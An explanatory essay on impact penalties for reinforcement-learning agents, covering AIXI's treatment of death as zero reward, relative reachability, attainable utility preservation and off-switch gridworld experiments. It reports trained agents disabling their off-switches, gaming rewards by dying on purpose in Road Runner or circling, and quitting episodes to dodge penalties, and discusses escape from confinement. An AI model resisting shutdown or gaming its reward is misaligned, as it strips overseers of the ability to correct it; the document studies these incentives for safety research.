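### Death as a state with zero reward

Martin and colleagues proved a general result about agents that can end their own run, using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI predicts what it will perceive next with *semimeasures*, which are like probability distributions but can add up to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying. If the probabilities of everything the agent might perceive next add up to 0.9, it has a 10 per cent chance of perceiving nothing more.

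They then built a second environment in which the probabilities do add up to 1. It has one extra percept, which takes up the missing 10 per cent, gives a reward of zero, and repeats forever once it has appeared. Because its reward is zero, the extra percept adds nothing to the agent's expected reward, so every policy has the same value in both environments. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore treats death as worth exactly zero, even though nobody specified that value.

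The agent compares every other action with that zero, so it avoids certain death when no reward is negative and seeks it when all rewards are negative. The theorems do not cover a mixture of positive and negative rewards, but the same comparison applies. In the example with 10 points and 1 point per step, continuing until the task is finished is worth 10 − n, and the agent stops when that is below zero.

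The comparison also explains why shifting every reward by the same amount can reverse the agent's behaviour. Without discounting, adding a constant c to each reward changes a policy's value by c times the expected number of steps left under that policy. This doesn't change the ranking of policies that all last equally long, but if the agent can end the run early, a negative c lowers the value of the longest-running policies most. For example, continuing for ten steps at 0.6 points each is worth 6, and ending the run at once is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of continuing to −4 and leaves the value of ending the run at 0.

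Martin and colleagues cautioned that no computer could run the agents in their proofs, and that real agents may differ. One difference is that a trained agent can learn that ending an episode stops its penalties, because ordinary training runs through thousands of episodes and the learning algorithm records how each one ended. AIXI can't observe its own death, so each risk it survives lowers its estimate of the chance of dying. On the path it actually follows, that estimate falls towards zero even when the true chance is higher.

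### Trained agents that ended their runs or prolonged them

Research on imitation learning offers evidence that this happens in practice, although the agents had no impact penalty. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an agent's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods usually assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends, often implicitly. One common reward formula gives only positive rewards, and another gives only negative ones. A third can give either, but its rewards tend to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily identifies the agent. Agents trained with the third formula commonly ended their episodes early to avoid further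 negative rewards instead of imitating the expert.

Positive rewards cause the opposite failure, in which an agent earns more by going round in circles than by heading straight for the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues described a world with two ordinary states and a goal, where the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With their figures and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert earns about 0.77 points. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing earns about 1.06, although the step back earns nothing.

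*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that test for this problem. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a bias towards ending episodes does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1, whatever it has learned about the task.

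*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same effect in measured episode lengths. In every environment tested, agents with positive rewards always ran until the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well in the simplest environments, where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In the GoToDoor environment, which had several ways to end an episode, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes but succeeded less often than agents with neutral rewards, which took slightly longer because they completed the task. The GoToDoor result is the closest to an agent that quits to avoid a penalty, since the agents with negative rewards were ending episodes without completing the task.

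Agents can also seek death when every reward is positive. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that trained agents are known to find in the Atari game Road Runner. The player is a bird that scores points by eating birdseed and knocking out a coyote, and it dies if the coyote touches it. The agent learns to get itself killed at a precise moment so that it repeats part of the first level. It scores more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

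A human player would not stay stuck like this, and the agent could probably have scored more in the long run by learning the second level. When the agent dies in Road Runner, it loses a life but play continues, and it dies because of the points it earns afterwards. The exploit is therefore not an example of the theorem about negative rewards. It does show that training can produce deliberate self-destruction without an impact penalty, when an agent's score happens to favour it.

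### Charging the agent for stopping

Giving every early ending the same penalty, C, is the most obvious way to keep an agent from ending its run, but it does not affect the choice between stopping at once, which scores −C, and finishing the task before stopping, which scores 10 − n − C. An agent with a 15-step task still prefers stopping at once to finishing and then stopping. It takes on the task only if C is above 10, because finishing and staying on until step 20, for a total of −10, then scores better than stopping at once.

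C must be larger in longer runs. In a run of 250 steps without discounting, finishing the same task and staying on to the end scores −240, so C would have to exceed 240 for the agent to take on the task. If C also applies when a person ends the run, the agent has a strong reason to disable its off-switch.

The designer could instead apply the penalty C only when the agent stops before finishing. With C = 10, the agent completes any task that takes fewer than 20 steps. But this requires a program that can distinguish finished work from abandoned work, and the agent will gain from any mistake the program makes. If an episode can end in several ways, as in GoToDoor, each kind of ending needs its own penalty.

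Kostrikov and colleagues gave the state after an episode ends its own reward at every remaining step. The discriminator learned this reward from how the expert's episodes ended. Martin and colleagues noted that a designer could likewise add an explicit death state and choose its reward. In the running example, the designer would subtract 1 point per step up to step 20, whether or not the agent was still on. Stopping at once would then score −20 and completing any of the three tasks would score −10, so the agent would complete a task. Unlike a fixed penalty, this penalty for stopping depends on the time remaining.

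Kostrikov and colleagues relied on expert demonstrations, which may not be available for an agent with an impact penalty. The agent's designer can get a similar result by continuing to measure the world after the agent stops. If the agent moved a vase, the vase's position then keeps adding to the penalty, so the agent gains nothing by ending the run. But the agent on the conveyor belt would still put the vase back, because that is now its only way to stop the penalty.

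### Adding a positive reward at every step

Another repair adds a constant to every reward so that the agent never loses points. In the running example, an extra 1 point per step cancels the penalty for staying on. Stopping at once scores 0 and finishing scores 10, however long the task takes, so the agent finishes any task it can complete before the run ends.

The designer has to add the right amount. If the designer adds 2 points instead, the agent earns 1 point for every step it stays on, even when it does nothing useful. Where completing the task ends the episode, the agent puts off finishing until the last moment. In an endless run with a discount factor of 0.996, it never finishes, because staying on earns it 250 points and the task gives only 10. Kostrikov and colleagues described this circling behaviour.

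An impact penalty also varies with what the agent does. To guarantee that no reward is negative, the constant must be at least as large as the highest penalty the agent could incur in one step, and some penalties have no upper limit. A constant that large makes staying in operation very valuable to the agent whenever its penalty is low.

The constant does not reduce the incentive to offset. The agent on the conveyor belt receives the constant at all 20 steps whether it leaves the vase on the floor or puts it back, so putting it back still scores higher.

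### Charging each change only once

The stepwise inaction baseline addresses both ways of escaping a recurring penalty, undoing the work and ending the run. This baseline includes everything the agent did before its latest action, so the agent is penalized for moving the vase only at the step when it does so. At the next step, the safe vase is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent avoided offsetting with this baseline under every measure they tried.

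It also removes the reason to end the run. An agent that has finished its work can do nothing for the remaining steps without penalty, which scores the same as stopping. If the penalties for a task would exceed its reward, the agent can do nothing from the start instead of shutting itself down.

Delayed effects are difficult to penalize. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated two futures, one from the state after the action and one from the state that a no-op would have produced, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and based the penalty on a comparison of the two. Turner and colleagues had compared them at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after that moment.

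These simulations require a model of how the world develops when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model. Their method for comparing all future steps assumed a world without chance, so it could not handle their off-switch environment, which involves chance. They therefore had no results of their own for stepwise inaction in that environment.

Penalizing an effect only once also removes the incentive for desirable offsetting. A robot that leaves the front door open receives a penalty for the likely damage when it opens the door, and closing the door later doesn't reduce that penalty. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the robot may even be penalized for closing the door, because its action is compared with doing nothing from that point on, which would let the wind break the vase.

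The result also depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself. They suggested comparing its actions with following the road instead, but found it hard to define such a default without tailoring it to each task.

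## Penalising only lost abilities: the agent that keeps itself running

An agent penalised for its empowerment gains by getting rid of its abilities. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure, *relative reachability*, that instead penalises an agent when it can no longer reach states of the world that it could have reached by default. An agent that cripples itself then incurs a very large penalty. But if someone is about to switch the agent off, it can disable its off-switch without penalty, and the trained agents did this in a small simulated world.

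### Counting the states that an agent has lost

The measure is built on the reachability of one state, y, from another, x:

R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᵣᴺ over all policies

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor for travel time. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the agent's highest possible probability of ever reaching y, which is either 1 or 0 in a deterministic world.

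Relative reachability compares the current state s with the baseline state s′, over all the states in the world:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over every state y, and |S| is the number of states. Because of the maximum with 0, states that have become easier to reach add nothing to the sum, so they can't offset states that have become harder to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted an average over all states because unreachability is too crude. It depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so it hits its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, and an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. They tested this in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner,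 where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and could later push it back, but the agent would then be on the other side of the box. Neither route allows a return to the exact starting state. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the shortest route under every baseline, whereas agents with relative reachability pushed the box to the right, because a box in a corner puts many more states out of reach.

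Comparing states one at a time also catches swaps that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss. The same paper works through a room with two vases and four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks one vase when both would have stayed whole, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so d is 1/2. If the second vase would have broken by default and the agent ends up with only the first broken instead, it can no longer reach the state in which only the second is broken, so d is 1/4. The swap doesn't change the agent's empowerment, which is one bit whichever vase is broken.

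### The price of a cut motor

In the example of the robot and the vase, take a baseline in which the robot still works and all 16 outcomes stay within its reach. Without discounting, the penalties are:

| What the robot does | Outcomes lost | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, or moves about | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 8 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Cuts its motor | 15 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 |

Cutting the motor now draws the largest penalty, whereas under an empowerment penalty it drew the smallest. Raising β is also safe in this example, because a robot that works carefully incurs no penalty at any β. Suppose again that the robot earns 12 points per step for 100 steps, and that it loses 60 points by going round the vase in its way. Breaking the vase at the start brings a penalty of 0.5β at every step, or 50β in all, so the robot goes round once β exceeds 1.2, and raising β further gives it no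 reason to stop working.

The protection weakens as damage accumulates. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first one halves the number of reachable states and adds 0.5 to the penalty. Breaking the second halves the remainder and adds 0.25, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. A robot whose job requires it to break something would therefore be less careful with everything else. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting each state using human feedback, since people care about some states much more than others. They also acknowledged that the exact measure can't be computed in environments much larger than a gridworld, because it requires checking whether every state can be reached from every other. The room with ten vases has 8,192 states and about 67 million such pairs.

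As with other recurring penalties, the robot can still gain by ending the run if that stops the penalty. If it had to break the vase to do its job, it is penalised 0.5β at every step. Stopping would incur a single penalty of at most 15/16 of β, which is less than the total of β for staying on for two more steps.

### When the default is being switched off

Now suppose a person will switch the robot off for good at noon unless the robot prevents it. After noon, the robot in the inaction baseline is off and can bring about only the outcome it is already in. A robot that has disabled its off-switch can still bring about all 16 outcomes, including that one. It has lost no abilities compared with the baseline, so it receives no penalty. Turner and colleagues made the same argument about a factory robot that hides from the people who want to correct it.

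The penalty doesn't push the robot to resist. The task reward does that, at 12 points for every step after noon, and the penalty does nothing to oppose it. The change of baseline also weakens the other protections:

| What the robot does | Robot works by default, losses only | Robot is off by default, losses only | Robot is off by default, gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables its off-switch | 0 | 0 | 15/16 |
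| Disables its off-switch and breaks the vase | 8/16 | 1/16 | 9/16 |
| Cuts its motor | 15/16 | 0 | 0 |

The vase loses most of its protection because an inert robot could not have done anything with it. Breaking it rules out only one outcome, in which the robot is where it stood and the vase is whole. The robot would now go round a vase in its way only if β exceeded 9.6, eight times the earlier figure. Cutting the motor incurs no penalty, since the robot was going to lose its abilities anyway. If the person will switch it off only with probability p, the expected penalty for cutting the motor is (1 − p) × 15/16, so the protection against self-disabling shrinks steadily as shutdown becomes more likely.

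In the last column, a robot that disables its off-switch gains 15 outcomes and is penalised for all of them. How an agent treats its off-switch should therefore depend on whether the penalty counts gains.

### The off-switch gridworld

Turner and colleagues designed a gridworld to test this. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it disables the off-switch by touching it. If it hasn't done so within two steps, the episode ends. It can't reach its goal in that time, so it can finish its task only by disabling the switch. The designers consider it best for the agent to leave the switch alone, even though the task then goes unfinished.

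Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in this world with the same procedure as in their conveyor-belt experiment. They used tabular Q-learning with 20 random seeds and searched eight values of β for the one that did best on the designers' hidden score. The agents explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then acted on what they had learned for another 1,000. They also had to learn which states they could reach from which others. An agent at first treated every state as unreachable from every other, and it learned new routes as it moved.

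| Measure | What it penalises | Inaction baseline | Starting-state baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Being unable to return to the baseline state | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Relative reachability | Losses only | Disabled the switch | Left the switch alone |
| Relative reachability | Gains and losses | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Attainable utility | Losses only | Disabled the switch | Left the switch alone |
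| Attainable utility | Gains and losses | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |

Discounting made no difference to either reachability measure, and the researchers tested attainable utility only with discounting. With the inaction baseline, the agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, as expected from the arithmetic. None of the eight values of β prevented this. That is fairly strong evidence, because an agent that disabled the switch got a hidden score of zero, so in choosing β the researchers were in effect searching for a value that would prevent the behaviour.

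Unreachability passed this test, probably because an agent that has removed its switch can't restore the world in which it did nothing. But the agent then receives the maximum penalty, so it has no reason to avoid further damage. The same weakness made agents push the box into the corner.

The starting-state results are less reassuring than they look. Krakovna and colleagues thought these agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible, but when Turner and colleagues tested a starting-state version of their own method, the agent disabled the switch. The outcome may also depend on the episode ending at shutdown. If the designer kept measuring afterwards, an inert robot would be penalised for losing 15 of the 16 outcomes it could reach at the start, and it could avoid that penalty by preventing the shutdown.

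The starting-state baseline also makes agents interfere with other people. In another of the gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent heads for an unrelated goal, which it can reach just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish. Agents penalised for relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away under this baseline, because once the customer eats it, no state in which the dish is still there can be reached. They left it alone under either inaction baseline. In an interview transcribed in Filan (2021), Krakovna saw a larger danger, that an agent trying to keep its options open might try to control its surroundings so that people can't remove those options.

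### An agent that freezes instead of stopping

Counting gains as well as losses did not work everywhere. *AI Safety Gridworlds* contains a different off-switch world, in which the agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a cell that has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends, but the agent can take a detour to a button that disables this mechanism. Krakovna and colleagues noted that their result does not carry over to this world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

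The layout may explain this. In the inaction baseline, the agent never enters the corridor, so it remains free to move. An agent that gets stuck loses nearly everything the baseline agent can do, and it is penalised for that loss at every remaining step, possibly dozens of times. Pressing the button prevents the loss and only preserves abilities the agent would have had by default, so there is little gain to penalise. Both kinds of penalty therefore give the agent a reason to press the button.

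People often switch a machine off because of something it has done. If the robot had stayed idle, nobody would have switched it off, so the baseline robot is still running. The penalty then treats being switched off as a loss of 15 outcomes out of 16. If the penalty continues after shutdown, the robot has a reason to disable its off-switch even without a task reward.

Krakovna and colleagues also cautioned that penalising all differences can hinder the agent from making desirable changes more than penalising only losses does. Suppose rubble blocks four of the robot's eight squares and its job is to clear them. Clearing the rubble raises the number of outcomes it can reach from 8 to 16, which incurs a penalty of 8/16, the same as for breaking the vase. The formula does not distinguish an off-switch from any other obstacle. A designer who wants the robot to clear rubble but leave the switch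 alone has to add that distinction in some other way, for instance through the weights on states.

### Credit for tasks that may come later

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar measure from an account of why side effects matter. A broken vase is a problem because someone may later want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete a possible future task. Each task is to reach a particular state, and the paper treats all states as equally likely goals.

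On its own, this reward would also make the agent take the sushi, since the dish might feature in a later task. The researchers prevented this by imagining a reference agent that starts from the baseline state and attempts the same task. Whichever agent arrives first has to wait for the other. If the agent needs n steps and the reference agent n′, the credit for that task is:

credit = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

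The agent can never get more credit for a task than the reference agent could. The relative reachability penalty is γⁿ′ minus this credit. In a deterministic world, the agent can't influence γⁿ′, so maximising the credit is equivalent to minimising the penalty.

The method does remove one reason for self-disabling. The agent receives a small share of the credit at each step of its current task. When the task ends, it immediately receives the full value of the shares it would have collected by staying in its final state for ever, so it can't avoid the consequences of what it has broken by ending the run.

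If the designer assumes that shutdown is final, the switched-off reference agent can complete only the task whose goal it has already reached. The cap removes credit for every other task, so a working robot in the running example scores the same as an inert one. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, with no task reward and no randomness, no policy scores higher than the baseline policy. But the proof allows ties, and here disabling the off-switch ties with doing nothing. Any task reward that requires the robot to stay on will break the tie in favour of disabling the switch.

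The designer could instead treat shutdown as the end of one task, after which a working agent starts the next from the same state. The reference agent would then keep its abilities, and an agent that had destroyed its off-switch would lose credit for every future task that needs the switch in place. This version might discourage tampering, but the designer must count the switch as part of the world and assume that the machine will run again. Both conclusions are inferences from the definitions, because the 2020 experiments had no off-switch. They covered the sushi belt, a vase, the box, and two puzzles with boxes and coins. Where the exact method was feasible, its agents caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. In the largest puzzle, which needed a neural-network approximation, agents caused about one side effect per episode with the extra reward and three without it.

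The 2020 paper also changed the recommended baseline from stepwise inaction to inaction from the very beginning, because an agent with the stepwise baseline has no incentive to close a door it has opened. Agents penalised only for losses had disabled their off-switch with the baseline that the paper now recommended.

In the interview with Filan, Krakovna called the choice of baseline an open question and named a drawback of the baseline her paper recommended. The longer an agent has been running, the less its surroundings resemble a world in which it never acted. This also affects shutdown, because owners would probably have switched off a machine that had sat idle for months. The baseline for a long-running agent may well contain an agent that is already off.

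## Penalising gains and losses alike: attainable utility preservation

An agent penalised for its abilities benefits from crippling itself, and one penalised only for losing abilities can disable its off-switch without penalty. Alexander Turner designed *attainable utility preservation* to prevent both. The method penalises any increase or decrease in how well the agent could pursue a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. The agent is therefore penalised for shutting itself down if it expects to keep running, and for preventing a shutdown if it expects one.

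### How the penalty works

The designer adds a set of *auxiliary goals* to the agent's task. The agent never pursues these goals, but estimates how well it could do on each one if it started now. Turner and colleagues generated each goal by giving every state in a small simulated world a random score between 0 and 1, and used 30 goals by default.

The attainable utility Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected total, with later points discounted, that the agent could get on goal i by taking action a in state s and then doing whatever serves goal i best. At every step, the agent works out this value twice for each goal, once for the action it is considering and once for a no-op. The penalty is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

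penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The size of this sum depends on how many points the auxiliary goals happen to award, which is arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divided it by the total that the agent could attain after a no-op:

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

reward after penalty = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here λ is the penalty factor, written as β in earlier formulas. Doubling every auxiliary score doubles both the penalty and the scale, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. With this stepwise inaction baseline, an idle agent incurs no penalty.

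Random goals can work because an agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues gave the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment and so becomes worse at making many kinds of widget. A robot that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also stays able to pursue the one its designers had in mind, even though nobody wrote that goal down. In their gridworlds, as few as five random goals were enough.

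The example of the robot and the vase in a world of eight squares shows how the penalty applies to self-disabling. Each of the 16 outcomes is an auxiliary goal, worth 1 if the robot can bring it about and 0 if it can't. The table gives the penalty divided by the scale.

| What the robot does | Robot works by default | Robot is off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 8/16 = 0.5 | 2/1 = 2 |
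| Cuts its motor | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 | 0 |
| Disables its off-switch | 0 | 15/1 = 15 |

When the robot is off by default, the scale shrinks from 16 to 1, because an inert robot can attain only the outcome it is already in. The penalty for preventing the shutdown is then 16 times what it would be under relative reachability with gains and losses. For self-disabling, the scale instead limits the penalty. An agent can't lose more than everything it could have attained by default, so as long as auxiliary scores are never negative, the penalty for crippling itself is at most λ, while the penalty for gains has no such limit. If an inert agent could attain nothing at all, the scale would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the designer has to define the scale so that it is always positive.

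### What it costs to end the run

In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal cell, and the episode then ends. Ending it reduces every attainable utility to zero, so the penalty equals the whole scale and their ratio is exactly 1. The agent's reward for reaching the goal is therefore:

1 − λ × 1 = 1 − λ

At the default λ of 0.67, that leaves 0.33 points, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing, so the agent finishes its task. If it could end the run without reaching the goal, it would score −0.67. Raising λ makes self-shutdown even less attractive, whereas raising the weight on an empowerment penalty makes it more attractive.

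When λ is above 1, finishing also scores less than doing nothing. Turner and colleagues reported that agents with such a λ never ended the episode by reaching the goal. The penalty is the same whether a run ends because the job is done or because the agent cuts it short, so a designer who sets λ too high out of caution gets an agent that does nothing.

The agent is penalised only once for shutting itself down, which limits the protection. Suppose the task reward also subtracts 0.1 points for every step, to encourage speed, and the agent cannot reach its goal. It would lose 2 points by idling for 20 steps but only 0.67 by shutting down immediately. The agent would shut down, because the impact penalty is too small to outweigh the task reward's incentive to do so.

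### Why the agent has to look more than one step ahead

The basic formula compares an action with a single no-op, which is too short a comparison when people are about to switch the agent off. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with one auxiliary goal, under which the agent earns a point for every step it stays on. At a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. The agent has two steps to disable its off-switch, and it shuts down if it does not do so in that time.

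If the agent disables the switch at the first step, it can attain 250 points. If it does nothing at that step, it can still attain about as much by disabling the switch at the second step. Turner and colleagues calculate the value attainable after doing nothing as 0.996 × 250 = 249, which makes the penalty 1. By their definitions the agent stays on in both cases, so the difference should arguably be 0, which strengthens their point. If the agent compared disabling the switch with being off, which is worth 0, the penalty would be 250.

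Dividing by a scale of 249 turns these penalties into about 0.004 and 1. Suppose the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch first. Ignoring discounting of the task reward, its total is then:

| Comparison | Total for disabling the switch and reaching the goal | At λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 1 − λ − 0.004λ | 0.33 |
| With actual shutdown | 1 − λ − λ | −0.34 |

With the short comparison, the agent disables its off switch unless λ is almost 1 or higher, and at those values it wouldn't finish any task that ends the run. With the long comparison, it leaves the switch alone once λ exceeds about 0.5, so a designer can choose a λ between 0.5 and 1 at which the agent does ordinary tasks and still accepts shutdown.

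The long comparison requires simulating several steps of inaction after each choice. An agent that learns only from trial and error has no model to run this simulation.

### Seven agents in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices with an ablation study, in which researchers change one part of a method at a time to find out which parts matter. Each of their five gridworlds contains one side effect that the agent should avoid:

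- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good;
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth;
- Correction: disabling the off-switch;
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back;
- Interference: stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent earns 1 point for its task. It loses 2 points for causing the side effect, on a score that only the researchers see. The agents learned their attainable utilities over 6,000 episodes, exploring entirely at random for the first 4,000. All of them then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, except for an ordinary learner with no penalty and a version of the method that used only the one-step comparison.

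| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One-step comparison, no model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
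| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Four of the penalised agents disabled the off-switch in Correction. Two of them, including the one with relative reachability, were penalised only for losses, so disabling the switch brought no penalty. The one-step agent failed because its no-op value already included what it could attain by disabling the switch a moment later. Turner and colleagues gave the same explanation for the agent with the starting-state baseline. Its values at the start also included what it could attain by disabling the switch, so disabling it changed them little.

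To pass Correction, an agent therefore needed a penalty for gains and a comparison with a future in which it was actually switched off. The inaction baseline provided both but led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Only the full method passed every test, and the results didn't depend on exactly how many steps the agents simulated.

These experiments are better evidence about whether agents resist shutdown than about whether they seek it, because the agents had no separate action for switching themselves off. The argument that they would not shut themselves down rests on the formula and on the result that the agents did not end the run when λ was above 1.

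### The off-switch results of 2018

An earlier version of the method, in Turner (2018), *Towards a New Impact Measure*, came with theorems about the off-switch. Every goal in this version gives a score between 0 and 1, and a deactivated agent scores 0 on all of them. The scale is also different. The designer builds a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the *impact unit*, and the designer allows the agent a budget of N such units. The agent subtracts the following amount from its task score:

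scaled penalty = penalty / (N × impact unit)

No plan can earn more than 1 point, so any action with a scaled penalty above 1 leaves the agent worse off than doing nothing, and the agent never takes it.

Lemma 4 in the post concerns an agent that would rather do nothing than prevent its shutdown or shut itself off, before any penalty is applied. Adding the penalty doesn't change this preference, because doing nothing carries no penalty and the penalty for the other two actions can't be negative. The method therefore never creates a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it. But the lemma doesn't apply to an agent that already had such a reason.

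Theorem 3 assumes that preventing shutdown is the action with the agent's highest expected task score. The agent still accepts shutdown if its scaled penalty for preventing it is above 1. Turner thought a cautious choice of N and of the impact unit would nearly always satisfy this condition. The proof also requires the impact unit to be greater than zero.

He worked through an example with three squares in a row and one auxiliary goal for being in each. The agent could reach any of them in the time available. The budget N is 1 and the impact unit is 0.5. If the agent believes that a person will switch it off with probability p, then doing nothing leaves each goal with an attainable utility of 1 − p. Disabling the switch raises this to 1, a change of p, and shutting itself down lowers it to 0, a change of 1 − p. Dividing by 0.5 gives the scaled penalties:

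| Probability of shutdown | Disables its off-switch | Shuts itself down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the task is worth 1 point and the agent can do it only while it is on. If the probability of shutdown is p, disabling the switch adds p to the agent's expected score but incurs a penalty of 2p. In this example, the agent therefore never gains by disabling the switch just to survive, however likely shutdown is. At 95 per cent, the penalty is well above 1, so the agent accepts shutdown even when that means giving up its whole task. At 0.1 per cent, both the penalty and the benefit are close to zero.

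A larger budget reverses this. With N = 3, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of p/1.5, or about 0.67p, but gains p, so the agent would disable it at any probability of shutdown. The protection holds only while N times the impact unit stays below 1, which is why Turner based the unit on something as trivial as a paperclip.

The post also includes a theorem that any action that changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal also changes how well it could pursue some other goal, so no useful plan avoids the penalty entirely. One commenter found the proof unclear and gave a simpler one, using a goal that gives 1 point for any history beginning with that action and 0 for any beginning with a no-op. This construction is so easy that the theorem seems weak. It relies on the penalty including every computable goal, however contrived, whereas a real agent's penalty would include only a few.

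### When off is the default

As the last row of the table shows, an agent that is certain to be switched off anyway receives no penalty for switching itself off. A robot that expects its owner to switch it off at noon could shut itself down a few minutes early with almost no penalty, perhaps while carrying a heavy box. The penalty gives it no reason to wait for the owner's decision, so only the task reward can keep it running until then.

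Turner's 2018 version has a safeguard for an agent that believes it will be off by the end of its planning period whatever it does. In that case, its long-term penalties all vanish, including the one for making a paperclip, and the rules impose a penalty of 1.01 on every action except the no-op. The agent therefore does nothing. This prevents it from shutting itself down, but it also means that the agent stops working as soon as it is sure a shutdown is coming. The 2019 formula has no such rule.

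At the other extreme, an agent that thinks shutdown very unlikely can disable its off-switch with almost no penalty. In the three-square example, survival alone doesn't give the agent enough reason to do this, but it might have another reason, such as the switch being in its way. Later penalties can't protect a switch that the agent has already disabled.

Turner's answer to unexpected shutdowns depends on the switch still working. In his example, the person has to bring out the off-switch before pressing it, and the agent initially gives this a 0.1 per cent chance of happening. When it sees the person bring out the switch, it becomes nearly certain of shutdown. Its default is now to be off, so disabling the switch would incur a penalty of far more than 1 point, and the agent lets the person press it.

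A commenter asked whether an agent that could seize control, but expects people to confine it to a box first, would be penalised more for seizing control than for going into the box. Turner replied that it would, because the agent goes into the box by default. The same reasoning implies that an agent would be penalised for escaping if it expected people to confine it, and for confining itself unprompted if it expected them to leave it free.

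Comparing each step with doing nothing can also make an agent more careful with jobs it can't safely abandon halfway. In one of the 2018 gridworlds, a dog crosses the agent's route. Stopping in the dog's path would cause harm, so the agent waits until near the end of its plan to cross.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* leaves open how an agent should reason about a shutdown that people later reverse. If the owner will switch the robot on again in an hour, being off for that hour hardly affects what it can attain in the long run, so the penalty is small both for preventing the shutdown and for causing it.

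### Whether the penalty leaves a useful agent

A penalty on gains also discourages useful work, such as clearing rubble. In the discussion of the 2018 post, one critic warned that this could "cripple" the agent by making it accept worse solutions than safety requires. The critic's example was a gridworld button that could represent either a supervisor's shutdown signal or a mere obstacle. The penalty treats both cases alike. The critic preferred to look for other ways to counter the survival incentive before accepting such a large loss, since people build advanced AI to have a large beneficial impact.

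Turner saw the agent's reluctance to improve itself as an advantage. He had a limited use in mind, a system that would answer technical questions and help researchers solve alignment problems. He agreed that low impact would not be enough in the long run, because someone would eventually set the impact budget too high. But if the agent could gain abilities without penalty, the rest of the impact measure might have to restrain an enormously powerful agent, so it would need to be almost perfect.

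Another critic doubted that the agent would do anything useful, and noted that a constant penalty of 1.01 would satisfy all but one of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure. This critic thought it hard for any measure to avoid relying on human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful things. If people accept the paperclip, but any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off, the agent might be unable to take any other action.

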